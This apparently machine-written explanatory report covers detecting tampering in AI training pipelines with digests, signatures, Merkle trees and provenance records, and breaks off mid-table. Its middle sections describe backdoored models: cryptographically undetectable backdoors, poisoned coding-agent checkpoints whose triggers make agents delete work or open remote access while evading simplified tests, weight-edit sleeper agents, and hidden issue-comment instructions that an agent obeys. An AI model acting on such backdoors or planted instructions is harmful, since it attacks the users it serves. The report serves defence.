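# Data integrity in AI pipelines: detecting tampering with checksums, tamper-evident logs and provenance records

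## What data integrity means and which tools protect it

Data has integrity if, since its owner accepted it, nobody has altered it without permission and no fault has damaged or lost any part of it. Banks and archives have long needed data integrity, and AI systems need it for the further reason that a model learns its behaviour from data. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and a large model has far too many of them for a reviewer to read. Chuvakin (2025), in *Same same but also different*, contrasts this with ordinary software, whose code an engineer can inspect. Someone who changes the training data can therefore change what the model does, and a reviewer who examines the weights may not notice.

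A pipeline is the series of steps that turns raw data into a working model. Each step takes in and produces artifacts, which are files or sets of files such as datasets, model weights, code and configurations.

### An example pipeline

Larkfield, a fictional insurance company, wants a model to mark each incoming claim "pay" or "investigate". A human investigator reads only the claims marked "investigate".

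The team first collects past claims from the company's archive and descriptions of accidents and losses from public web pages. A script removes duplicates and broken text, which leaves 600,000 records from the archive and 400,000 from the web. An outside contractor then labels all 1,000,000 of them. The team stores the labeled records in rented cloud storage as 1,000 files of 1,000 records each, and the files stay there for some months.

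Larkfield cannot afford to train a language model from scratch, so it downloads one from a public website. Another company trained that model on data Larkfield has never seen. The team fine-tunes the model by briefly continuing its training on Larkfield's own labelled records, using rented processors. It then releases the new weights to an internal server, and the branch offices load them from there to use on real claims.

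By that point, a contractor, a cloud provider, another AI developer and the owners of many websites have contributed to the system, along with Larkfield's own staff.

### Unchanged is not the same as true

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency (NSA), other US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, takes its definition of integrity from a US intelligence community lexicon. For data on the move, integrity is "the degree to which data has verifiably not been changed unexpectedly", whether by a person or by something else, such as a program. The word "verifiably" is important. Larkfield's files may well be intact after months in storage, but the team cannot rely on that without a way to check.

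Definitions of data integrity vary, which can mislead. One lexicon includes how far data can be trusted because of its origin and history. *Data integrity*, a glossary page from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists several definitions that cover only unauthorised changes and one that adds accidental changes. It also lists a definition from US statute that counts authenticity as part of integrity. For choosing checks, the most useful sense is the narrow one, which covers only whether data has changed, including by accident. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) uses the narrow sense. It defines integrity as whether data values have stayed constant, and uses other terms for whether the information is correct and whether its source deserves trust.

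Data integrity is separate from accuracy, authenticity and secrecy. Suppose one of Larkfield's records describes a staged car accident, and the contractor labelled it "pay" by mistake. If the record reaches fine-tuning exactly as the contractor delivered it, the record is intact even though its label is wrong. Comparing files cannot establish whether a label is accurate. A dataset may also arrive undamaged from someone who only pretended to be the contractor, so integrity does not guarantee authenticity. Nor does integrity depend on secrecy, since a public dataset can be intact and an intruder may be able to corrupt an encrypted file without learning its contents.

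A file can therefore be unchanged and still contain false information. This matters most for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants or alters training data to make the resulting model misbehave. A small number of planted documents can be enough. If they were in the dataset when the team accepted it, every later integrity check will pass.

### The tools

A **checksum** is a short value that a program calculates from data and stores or sends along with it. Anyone who later uses the data repeats the calculation and compares the two values. The simplest checksum is a single parity bit, which records whether the number of ones in the data is odd or even. It detects a fault that flips one bit but misses one that flips two, because the second flip restores the original parity. Practical checksums such as the cyclic redundancy check (CRC) catch far more errors, but they are designed to detect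 accidental changes, and an attacker can alter a file so that its CRC stays the same.

A **cryptographic hash function** is designed to withstand that attacker. It turns a file of any size into a fixed-length output called a digest. The widely used SHA-256 produces a digest of 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. NIST's *Cryptographic hash function* lists the properties such a function should have, two of which bear directly on tampering. First, given one file, it should be infeasible to find a different file with the same digest. This stops an intruder from replacing a stored file with an altered one that matches. The second property is more demanding, and requires that it be infeasible to find any two files that share a digest. This guards against a dishonest supplier. Without it, Larkfield's contractor could prepare a harmless dataset and a poisoned one with the same digest, submit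 the harmless one for approval, and swap them afterwards.

Larkfield can use digests to check whether an artifact has changed. It can list its 1,000 files and their digests in a manifest, or combine the digests in a Merkle tree, whose single top value covers them all.

Anyone can compute a file's digest, so a team that needs to know who approved the file needs a **digital signature**. The signer uses a private key to compute the signature from the file (in practice, from its digest), and anyone with the matching public key can verify it. Verification fails if the file changes by one character or if someone without the private key produced the signature. NIST's *digital signature* notes that a signature protects authenticity and integrity but not confidentiality.

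What the signer meant is another matter. The contractor's signature on a dataset might mean "we labelled this", or "we checked this", or only "we sent this". SLSA's *Software attestations*, part of a framework for securing software supply chains, describes the bare signature as conveying a single bit of information, whose meaning the two parties have to agree on separately. An **attestation** removes the ambiguity. It is a signed statement that identifies an artifact, normally by its digest, and sets out a claim about it: for example, that a particular script produced this model from these input files. The signature then establishes who made the claim. It does not make the claim true, and a careless or dishonest signer can attest to something false. (Hardware engineers use "remote attestation" for something else, a processor's proof of which code it is running.)

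**Provenance** is the record of where an artifact came from and what people and programs did to it. Chuvakin suggests that this record should show the artifact's origin, who created, changed or trained it, which datasets were used in the training, and which source code generated it. Attestations are one way to write provenance down so that others can check it. Chuvakin calls provenance "tamper-proof", which overstates what signatures can do. They make later edits detectable, but an intruder may still be able to delete the whole record.

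Larkfield will also want to know whether anyone has edited the record itself, since an administrator who alters a training file may well be able to delete the line that mentions the change. A **tamper-evident log** makes such edits detectable. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach require the log's operator to be able to prove that each entry is still present and that the current log agrees with what others saw earlier. They assume that the operator may be dishonest, and they rely on auditors who keep asking for these proofs. A log that nobody audits gives much less protection, because an edit could go unnoticed for years.

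### Preventing, detecting and tracing

These tools don't stop anyone from changing a file. Access controls do, by limiting who can write to the storage, but they sometimes fail. According to Shirey, an integrity service can detect and report changes, but preventing all changes would require a system that has no errors and that no malicious user can access.

Suppose file 412 of Larkfield's dataset fails its check in March. The mismatch shows that the file differs from the version the team accepted, but not who changed it, when, or whether the cause was an intruder or a bad disk. To trace the change, the team needs logs of who wrote to the storage. To learn which models it has already trained on the damaged file, it needs provenance records. The team also needs a clean copy to repair the file, because nobody can rebuild 1,000 records from a 64-character digest.

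All of this depends on comparing the data with a reference value, and a check is only as reliable as that value. If Larkfield keeps its manifest in the same cloud folder as the dataset, an intruder who can write to the folder can alter a file, compute the new digest and put it in the manifest. The check then passes because the manifest was stored where the intruder could change it, even though the hash function worked correctly. Shirey makes the same point about messages in transit, where an attacker who changes the data can change the accompanying checksum to match.

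The reference therefore has to be stored where the attacker cannot change it, but it can be public. Larkfield could publish its digests in a newspaper without weakening them, as long as it compared its files with the printed copy. More practically, it could keep the manifest in a separate system with separate passwords, or sign it. Signing reduces the problem but does not remove it, because the public key becomes the reference value, and an attacker who can replace that key on the checking machine can sign a forged manifest with their own key. For a tamper-evident log, the reference is an auditor's own earlier copy of a value that summarises the log.

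A digest can reveal only changes made after it was computed. NSA recommends that curators of web datasets attach a hash to each item they list, so that users can check the item when they download it. A match shows that the item has not changed since the curator listed it, but not whether it was altered earlier.

### Why testing the finished model is not enough

Testing whether Larkfield's finished model sorts claims correctly is worth doing and will catch many faults. It does not remove the need to protect the files, because it is weak against backdoors. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker.

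A random test is unlikely to include a rare trigger. If a fraction *p* of ordinary claims contains the trigger, the chance that a random test of *n* claims includes at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or roughly *np* when that product is small. For a trigger that appears in one of every billion claims, a test of 10,000 claims has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of including it. An attacker can choose an even rarer trigger.

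In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that in some cases neither a cleverer test nor a direct study of the weights would reveal a backdoor. They imagine a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The dishonest firm returns an accurate model but keeps a secret key, which lets it alter any application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the model approves it. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish models trained this way from honestly trained ones. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

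The first of the two main backdoor constructions works on any classifier, and a tester who can only submit inputs and observe outputs cannot detect it. The firm adds a component that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature on the rest and, if so, overrides the normal output. Finding an input that triggers it amounts to forging a signature. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nearly all of cryptography rests on the same assumption. Someone who inspects the model's internals might still notice the extra component.

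The second construction works even against a tester who has the complete weights and the training data, but it applies to a much narrower class of networks, those with one hidden layer and random first-layer weights that training does not change. The firm draws those weights from a distribution that looks random but contains a hidden pattern. Detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard. A variant for another type of network relies on the hardness of a statistical problem called sparse PCA. Because the firm otherwise runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data, digests of the dataset and the code would match, and a training record that omits the source of the random numbers would miss the tampering.

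The proof assumes that the attacker is the trainer and controls the whole training procedure, or at least its randomness. It does not show that every backdoor is undetectable, or that anyone can hide one this well in a modern language model. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the lattice construction has a further weakness, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find manipulated inputs at least as strong as those the key provides. Their own construction covers deep networks and fixes this weakness. It is also harder to detect, since even a tester with unlimited computing power gains only a small advantage over guessing. But it too requires a frozen random first layer, which standard language models lack, and its backdoor instead makes two distant inputs produce almost the same output. They also describe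 a 2024 extension of the original work to language models, but it depends on a form of program obfuscation that is still far from practical.

Attackers who can only poison data are in a weaker position. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples, as they would if Larkfield's contractor were the culprit. If training on such examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn to recognise it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the reconstruction of the trigger rule either both succeeded or both failed. However, the defender needs examples already marked as containing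 the trigger or not, which Larkfield is unlikely to have before an incident. The theorem also concerns reconstructing a trigger rule, which is a different task from noticing that a backdoor exists.

Another response is to remove backdoors without looking for them. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. The method puts random, related questions to the suspect model and combines the answers, so that an attacker who has corrupted a few chosen inputs gains little. The guarantee holds when the correct labels follow certain mathematical patterns, for example when they are close to a linear or polynomial function of the input. There is no obvious reason why "pay" and "investigate" would follow such a pattern across a million free-text claims. A general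 method may not exist. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the attacker's trigger is a random input, and finds that efficient defence is impossible for classes of functions rich enough to support obfuscation.

Larkfield therefore has to protect the steps it controls as it carries them out, because it may be unable to recover the evidence from the weights later. It can do less for the downloaded model. It can confirm that it received the file the developer published, but it depends on the developer's honesty and records for everything that happened before publication.

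## Finding where a pipeline can be altered, and by whom

Before a team chooses checks, it needs a list of the places where someone or something could change its artifacts. The useful unit is the hand-off: the point where an artifact passes from one person, program or machine to the next, or sits in storage until the next step needs it. For each hand-off, the team answers five questions:

1. What passes through here?
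2. Who or what can write to it?
3. What could a change do to the finished model?
4. Which check would notice the change?
5. Who can alter the reference value that the check relies on?

A list of places where a pipeline can be altered should include scripts, settings and software libraries as well as data, because a changed setting can do as much harm as a changed dataset. *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), describes each step in a pipeline as turning input artifacts and parameters, such as a configuration file, into output artifacts.

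To find out who can alter the pipeline, the team should read the permissions in the storage system, the code repository and the software that starts training jobs. Job titles are a poor guide. Backup programs and automated accounts can often write to more places than any employee. Some people also have indirect access. For example, an engineer who can edit the cleaning script can change every record it produces, even without permission to edit the dataset.

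For Larkfield, the answers to the first four questions look like this.

| Hand-off | Who or what can write there | What a change could do | What would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive to collection script | Claims staff, archive administrators, the export program | Give wrong facts about past claims, or omit claims | Counts and totals compared with the archive |
| Web pages to collection script | Site owners, people who post there, buyers of expired domains | Plant misleading accident descriptions | Review of the content |
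| Collected records through the cleaning script | Data engineers, authors of the libraries it uses, coding agents | Drop or distort many records at once | Code review, a rerun with a trusted copy of the script, tests on the output |
| Records to the contractor and back | Labellers, the contractor's administrators | Attach wrong labels, or alter the text | A second labelling of a sample; digests of the text Larkfield sent |
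| Cloud storage | Staff with write access, the cloud provider, faulty hardware | Replace, damage or delete files | A manifest stored elsewhere |
| Public website to Larkfield (downloaded model) | The developer, the website's operator, intruders at either | Bring a backdoor into the finished model | The developer's signature, but only for changes after signing |
| Files to rented processors for fine-tuning | Engineers who can edit the job, the processor provider | Change what the model learns, or spoil the run | Digests of data, code and settings, taken as the run starts |
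| Finished weights to internal server | Release staff, server administrators | Substitute another model | A signed digest from the end of training |
| Internal server to branch offices | Server administrators, branch technicians | Give one office a different or damaged model | A digest check each time the model loads |

Some rows cover several places. For a downloaded artifact, *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) considers tampering on the connection between the provider and the website, at a compromised website, on the connection between the website and the user, and on the user's own storage. If Larkfield checks the model only when the download finishes, it will miss a change made on its own disk a week later.

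The team should work first on rows where many people have write access and the last column is weak. At Larkfield, those are the web pages, the contractor's labels and the downloaded model. In each case, someone can make a harmful change before Larkfield computes any digest.

### Accidents and attacks at each step

**Ingestion** brings data in from outside. Suppose an upgrade to Larkfield's archive switches the distance each car has travelled from miles to kilometres but keeps the column's old name. Cars in newer claims then seem to have travelled 1.6 times as far. A digest comparison still passes because each file arrives exactly as the archive sent it, but a plot of the median distance by month would show a sudden jump.

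An attacker may not need access to Larkfield's systems to tamper with data at ingestion. For example, a dishonest repair shop could post invented accident descriptions on pages that the script collects. Chaudhuri and colleagues place their first supply chain risk at this stage because an attacker can poison data before or during ingestion.

**Transformation** includes cleaning, labelling and reformatting. When the team joins the contractor's labels to the records, one stray header line could shift every label down by a row. Suppose 10 per cent of the claims deserve "investigate" and the claims are in random order. After the shift, about 18 per cent of the records carry the wrong label, and only about 10,000 of the 100,000 records marked "investigate" deserve it. Counting the labels wouldn't expose the error, because the total for each label barely changes. But if the labels were otherwise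 right, a reviewer who read 50 random records would have only about a 1 in 20,000 chance of seeing no error.

That kind of sampling works poorly against a careful insider. An employee might edit the cleaning script to drop 200 claims in which investigators had caught one repair shop cheating. The training data would then contain only honest claims from that shop. Sampling the remaining records cannot expose the edit, because they are all correct. The total would not look odd either, since the script routinely removes far more than 200 duplicates. To catch the edit, the team has to compare the script with the version a colleague approved, or keep the removed records with a reason for each removal.

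Digests are most effective for files in **storage**. An engineer restoring a backup may accidentally mix an old copy of a file with newer ones, or a hardware fault may damage a file. An intruder may replace a shard (one of the files that make up a large dataset) with another that has the same name and number of records. Checking the files against a manifest of digests that the intruder cannot edit reveals all three kinds of change.

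Stored weights can also be altered, and the edit can be very small. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how changing fewer than ten neurons could plant a backdoor in a capable agent. Microsoft also found that frontier AI agents could identify the unusual edits. Kobie (2026), in *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, reports that nobody had yet spotted the technique in real use. A team with a trusted digest of the original weights can detect such an edit without an AI agent, by comparing that digest with one computed from the stored weights.

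**Transfer** can go wrong by accident, as when a download stops early or a copying job skips the last three files, or deliberately, when an attacker on the connection substitutes another file. A digest from the sender detects the accidents, but it detects the substitution only if the digest reached Larkfield by a route the attacker does not control.

### Why a wrong transformation passes every later checksum

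Suppose a script transforms the raw data incorrectly. The team stores the faulty output and records its digest as the reference value. Months later, a checking program computes the digest of the stored file. It matches the reference value because the file has not changed since the team stored it.

Revealing the fault would require comparing the digest of the actual output, *H*(*T*′(*x*)), with the digest of the correct output, *H*(*T*(*x*)), which nobody has computed. Computing more digests of the existing files or using a stronger hash function would not help, and a signature on the output would only show who approved the shifted labels. Running the same script again produces the same wrong file with the same digest, which may make the team more confident in it.

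The team therefore needs some independent knowledge of what *T*(*x*) should look like. If the script gives identical results each time, the team can run a separately reviewed copy on the original data and compare outputs. It can also run the script on a few records whose correct outputs are known. The simplest way to protect labels is to give every record an identifier and store it with the label, so that the program always joins the two by identifier rather than by row position.

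A rerun is possible only if the original data still exists. NSA recommends storing each lasting change to a data element as a new entry that documents the change and is signed by the person who made it. Chaudhuri and colleagues call the record of such operations lineage. Larkfield's lineage should include the digest of the script as it ran, because an insider could restore the approved script after the run, and anyone who later checked the code repository would find nothing wrong.

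### The ByteDance intern

Training code can be altered in the same way. In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern who it said had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. Tech.co's *TikTok Parent ByteDance Fired an Intern for Sabotaging AI Training* quotes the company's statement.

The affair became widely known in October, when rumours of serious damage to ByteDance's large language model spread on Chinese social media. ByteDance later sued the former intern. According to the South China Morning Post, the company accused the intern of tampering with code and sabotaging a training project, and demanded 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. The Haidian District Court in Beijing accepted the case.

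ByteDance confirmed the interference but dismissed rumours that it had caused millions of dollars in losses and affected thousands of graphics processors, according to Digital Watch's *ByteDance sues former intern for $1.1 Million*. People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* reports that the company also said the disruption was limited to one research project and did not affect its main commercial operations. The detailed accusations come from ByteDance itself, and it is unclear how long the interference lasted, how the company discovered it or whether the court has ruled.

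Gan and Ghodsi cite the case as an insider attack and attribute it, along with several others, to the lack of any check that datasets and models are authentic. That explanation only partly fits the accusation, because if the intern altered code, the dataset and starting weights could have matched their digests in every run while the code spoiled the result. To detect this, the team would also have needed digests of the training code and settings, taken when each job started.

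The case also suggests that a person's reputation is a poor guide to risk. Xu (2024), in *Ex-Intern Sued by ByteDance ... Wins Global AI Paper Award*, reports that in December 2024 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, gave an award to a paper that the intern had co-authored and that ByteDance had published with Peking University. If the accusation is right, a company that watched only its weak or unknown contributors would have missed him.

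### Microsoft's study of poisoned coding agents

A supplier can build a fault into the product without having to get past colleagues, as an insider must. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post from November 2026, describes how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. A coding agent is a language model that reads files and runs commands on a programmer's machine through a program called a harness.

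*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed results for checkpoints. The study is by Microsoft and Northeastern University and shares three authors with the post. It considers an attacker who fine-tunes a backdoor into a freely available model and publishes the result as an improvement. The attacker cannot choose who downloads the model and has no further control over it. The backdoor stays dormant until an agent running the model reads something that contains the trigger, such as a file in a code repository. The model then issues a harmful command in the standard format that harnesses execute. In the tests, these commands deleted the user's work, leaked what the user typed or opened the machine to remote access.

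The researchers used two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They began with about 2,400 examples of correctly solved coding tasks and added either 600 or 1,200 poisoned ones. They paired each poisoned example with a clean version without the trigger or the harmful command, which taught the model to react only to the trigger. With the clean versions included, poisoned examples made up a sixth or a quarter of the training set. In a short second stage, the researchers rewarded the model for solving ordinary tasks, to restore skills that the first stage had damaged.

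On five public code repositories that the models had not seen in training, the attack succeeded in 84 to 95 per cent of trials when a quarter of the examples were poisoned, and in 33 to 63 per cent when a sixth were. In a separate test of one harmful command, the attack never succeeded on those repositories when a twelfth or less of the training set was poisoned. The models almost never issued a harmful command without the trigger.

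Ordinary performance tests would give a user little warning. After the second stage, the smaller model scored 35.6 per cent on one coding benchmark, against 31.0 for the original model, and 40.9 on another, against 42.9. Syros and colleagues conclude that the second stage recovers most or all of the lost skill, but this overstates the recovery of the larger model, whose score on the second benchmark fell from 54.3 to 47.4 per cent after poisoning and was still 47.3 at the end. The gap is much smaller if runs that hit the time limit are left out. The smaller model's gain on the first benchmark is also less impressive than it looks, because the original model did not get the extra training.

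The researchers could also make the backdoor work in only one harness. When the poisoned models ran in Claude Code with a particular tool available, the trigger worked in 63 per cent of trials for the smaller model and 95 per cent for the larger. Without that tool, or in a different harness, it never worked. A team that tests a downloaded model in a simplified setup could therefore use the right trigger and still not detect the backdoor.

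Integrity checks do not help here, because the file is exactly what its publisher intended. Safe file formats and model scanners do not help either. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) points out that they address code that runs when a model loads, whereas a backdoor in the weights acts later.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning might catch the attack. The models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before acting, and when the researchers removed that reasoning from the training examples, the attack's success rate on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1 per cent or less. But Syros and colleagues also cite work in which a poisoned model's reasoning looks entirely harmless, so this defence may not last. They recommend attention to a model's provenance, limits on which tools an agent can use, and testing in the harness where the agent will run.

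A defender has a better chance of detecting a poisoned dataset than a poisoned checkpoint. If Larkfield did the training itself, its staff could read the examples beforehand, and a trigger phrase that appeared in a sixth of them would be fairly easy to find.

### Ranking attackers by access

The answer to the map's fifth question, who can alter the reference value, determines which checks work against which attacker. The table is ordered only roughly from least access to most, because a supplier has complete control over its own product and usually none over anything else.

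| Attacker | Controls this attacker can defeat | Controls that still work |
|---|---|---|
| Outside contributor | Digests and signatures made after the team accepts the data | Content review; limits on how much one source can supply |
| Supplier | The same, plus the supplier's own signatures and attestations | Independent relabelling; tests the supplier did not choose; restricting what the model can do |
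| Employee with write access | Access controls, and any manifest or review the employee can approve alone | A manifest in a separate system; approval by a second person; logs the employee cannot edit |
| Compromised AI agent with write access | The same as the account it uses | The same, if the agent cannot approve its own changes |
| Administrator who also controls the logs | Every check whose reference value, key or log the administrator can rewrite | Copies of digests and log summaries held by someone else |

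An **outside contributor** can tamper with training data through user feedback as well as web pages. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes people provoking bad answers from a model and then rating those answers "thumbs up", which poisons any later training on user feedback. If Larkfield ever retrains on ratings from its branch offices, it will need to add a row for them to its map.

Outsiders may also alter a model long before Larkfield downloads it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who only plants documents in the text used for a model's first, general training. According to Syros and colleagues, the experiments used between 2,500 and 500,000 planted documents in a collection of 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and the backdoor could survive later training on clean data. The test was simpler than Syros and colleagues'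 own, with one fixed type of command and a single exchange with the user, but it suggests that an honest supplier can pass on a backdoor without knowing it.

An **employee** is the first attacker on the list who can change a file after Larkfield has accepted it, and so the first whose changes digests can detect. *AI Integrity* considers an attacker who trains a poisoned model separately and swaps it for the real one, and recommends signing checkpoints and verifying provenance at each stage. These measures protect Larkfield as long as the person who can replace the weights cannot also sign them.

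A stolen password or access token gives an outsider the same access as its owner. StepSecurity, a software security company, describes an attacker who used a stolen publishing token to upload a package directly to a public registry, bypassing the project's automated build. The ranking should therefore be based on what each account can do, regardless of who normally uses it.

Tampering is hardest to detect when the same administrator runs the storage, the manifest and the logs, because that person can make all three agree after a change, and every check inside the company then passes. The NSA recommends a signed, append-only record of data changes so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". Larkfield would not get that protection if one administrator held both the signing key and the only copy of the record. Even emailing the manifest's digest to an outside auditor each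 week would help, because the administrator could not change the copies already sent.

An **AI agent** has whatever access its account has, and an attacker may be able to use that access without stealing the account. The agent's model may contain a backdoor, as in *Kerkoporta*, or the agent may follow instructions hidden in something it reads. Microsoft describes an attacker who placed instructions inside a comment in an issue (a request or bug report filed with a software project). People viewing the issue in a browser could not see the comment, but the agent read the underlying text.

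If a Larkfield coding agent can edit the cleaning script and also reads issues that anyone can file, a stranger may be able to change the training data without a password. Next to each agent, the map should list everyone who can write text it reads. Larkfield can then stop the agent from reading outside text, or require a person to approve its edits before the script runs.

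## Computing digests for datasets and models

Several rows of Larkfield's map depend on digests. Before computing any, the team has to choose a hash function, decide exactly which bytes go into it, and decide whether to compute one digest for the whole dataset or one for each part. A poor choice can cause false alarms or leave a real change undetected.

### Why a CRC does not stop an attacker

A CRC is the remainder from a division. The program treats the file as one enormous number, divides it by a fixed number and keeps what is left over. (Real CRCs use a binary form of division without carrying, but the principle is the same.)

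Suppose the file contains only a claim amount, 5,000, and the divisor is 97. The checksum is the remainder, 53. An accidental change goes undetected only if it shifts the number by an exact multiple of 97, which happens in about one random error in 97. The common CRC-32 has a 32-bit remainder, so it misses about one random error in 4.3 billion. It detects every error confined to 32 or fewer consecutive bits.

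Suppose an attacker wants to raise the claim to about 9,000. That number leaves a remainder of 76, so it would fail the check. The attacker subtracts 23 and writes 8,977, which leaves 53 and passes. In a real file, the attacker can make any change and then adjust four bytes somewhere harmless, such as an unused field. Finding the right four bytes means solving 32 linear equations, which a laptop does instantly.

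Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for SHA-256. NIST's *Hash Functions* gives its collision strength as 128 bits, so finding two files with the same digest should take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. At a billion billion attempts per second, that would need roughly 11 trillion years. Creating a file that matches the digest of an existing one is even harder. Under NIST's formula, the strength against this attack is lower for very long files, but it is still about 218 bits for a 20-terabyte file.

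CRCs take little compute and suit disks and network links, where faults are the main concern. For anything a person might alter, Larkfield should use a cryptographic hash, which also detects accidental changes.

### Which hash functions are still sound

MD5 and SHA-1 are broken for this use. SandboxAQ's *Hash functions* notes that anyone with a desktop PC can easily find two files with the same MD5 digest, and attackers have used such collisions in practice. Researchers announced the first full SHA-1 collision in February 2017. NIST tells US federal agencies to use the SHA-2 or SHA-3 families instead.

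Many older datasets come with a list of MD5 digests. These can still detect accidental corruption, and nobody has found a practical way to create a file that matches the MD5 digest of a file someone else made. However, they do not protect against a supplier who prepares a clean file and a poisoned one with the same digest.

SHA-256 (part of the SHA-2 family), SHA-3, BLAKE2 and BLAKE3 are all sound choices, although NIST has not approved BLAKE2 or BLAKE3.

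AI systems have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography, so a team should expect this list to change. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the AES cipher, neither of which is a hash function. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. This is some reassurance about hash functions such as SHA-256, because one of those standards, the signature scheme SLH-DSA, is built entirely from them. The reassurance does not fully extend to collisions, because SLH-DSA's designers avoided relying on collision resistance.

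Larkfield can prepare by writing the name of the hash function next to every digest. For artifacts it will keep for years, it can record both a SHA-256 and a SHA3-256 digest. The two functions have very different designs, and an attacker would have to defeat both with the same pair of files.

### Building a Merkle tree

To build a Merkle tree over four labelled claims, the team computes a digest of each record, covering its identifier, text and label. These four digests are the leaves. The team then joins leaves 1 and 2 and computes a digest of the result, and does the same with leaves 3 and 4. Finally, it joins those two digests and computes a digest of the result, which is the root.

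The table shows what happens when someone changes the label of claim 3 from "investigate" to "pay". The digests are invented and cut to four characters.

| Part of the tree | Computed from | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | Claim 1, "pay" | 3fa1 | 3fa1 |
| Leaf 2 | Claim 2, "pay" | 9c07 | 9c07 |
| Leaf 3 | Claim 3, "investigate", then "pay" | b52e | **17d8** |
| Leaf 4 | Claim 4, "pay" | 60ab | 60ab |
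| Node A | Leaves 1 and 2 | e419 | e419 |
| Node B | Leaves 3 and 4 | 0d73 | **8af6** |
| Root | Nodes A and B | 72c5 | **f90e** |

A single digest of the whole dataset would also have changed, but the tree lets Larkfield prove that one record was in the dataset without handing over the rest. Suppose a court expert wants to know whether claim 3, labelled "investigate", was in the training data. Larkfield gives the expert the record, leaf 4 and node A. The expert computes leaf 3 from the record, combines it with leaf 4 to get node B, combines node B with node A to get the root, and compares the result with a root that Larkfield published before the dispute.

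Each doubling of the dataset adds only one digest to the proof. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, a tree over 1,000,000 records has 20 levels above the leaves, and a proof needs about 20 digests. With SHA-256 that is 640 bytes, whereas a list of all the leaf digests would take 32 megabytes. Tamper-evident logs use the same kind of proof.

The proof does reveal the digest of a neighbouring record. If that record is short and predictable, the expert could guess its contents and confirm the guess by computing the digest. Adding a secret random value to each record before hashing prevents this.

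A tree is also unsafe if the program hashes records and joined digests in the same way. An attacker can then pass off the joined leaves 3 and 4 as a record, because they hash to node B. The standard safeguard, which Ali and Cassioli (2026) use in *Structure-Aware Merkle Trees for Tamper-Localizable Dataset and Model Integrity*, is to put "leaf:" or "node:" in front of the data before hashing it.

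Another problem arises when a level has an odd number of digests and the program pairs the last one with itself. Three records A, B and C then have the same root as four records A, B, C and C. Putting each record's position or unique identifier into its leaf removes the ambiguity.

### Fixing the form of the data first

Suppose the contractor's software ends every line of text with two characters, as Windows programs often do, and Larkfield's import program replaces each pair with a single character. The words in the records stay the same, but all 1,000 file digests change. If this keeps happening, the staff may stop taking mismatches seriously.

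The simplest remedy is to keep the exact bytes that the contractor delivered and compute the digest from them. Once the data has passed through a database or changed format, the two sides also need a canonical form, which is one agreed way of writing the data as bytes.

| What to fix | How honest parties come to differ | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| File order | One program puts "file10" before "file2", another after it | Sort full file names byte by byte |
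| Record order | A database returns the same rows in a new order | Sort by record identifier |
| Text encoding | "é" can be one character, or an "e" followed by an accent | UTF-8, one Unicode normal form, one line ending |
| Compression | Two versions of a compressor turn the same text into different bytes | Hash the uncompressed data |
| Floating-point format | 0.1 has different bytes in 32-bit and 64-bit form, and text files may say 0.1 or 0.10 | State the precision, byte order and text format |
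| Metadata | Archive files often store owners and modification times | Leave these out, or set them to fixed values |

The canonical form must also mark where each item ends. If a program joins fields with nothing between them, identifier 12 with label 3 and identifier 1 with label 23 both become "123" and share a digest. Writing each field's length in front of it prevents this, and NIST has standardised a function called TupleHash for the same purpose. The way data is divided into records can also change the result. According to documentation in the hashing code of Meta (2025), adding "Hello" and " World" as two objects gives a different result from adding "Hello World" as one.

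An attacker can also change anything the canonical form leaves out without affecting the digest. If Larkfield sorts its records before hashing, for example, the check will not detect reordering, although the order of the examples can affect what a model learns. If a record contains two fields named "label", the checking program may read the first and the training program the second, so the team would approve one label and train on another. The team should use the same code to read records in both programs, and reject records that break the format.

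A canonical form cannot remove every difference. If Larkfield converts its model from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, nearly every weight changes slightly. The converted model is a new artifact, so it needs its own digest and a record of how the team made it.

### Choosing what to hash

A team can compute digests at several levels of detail, and can use more than one at once.

| Input to the hash | Main use | Main drawback |
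|---|---|---|
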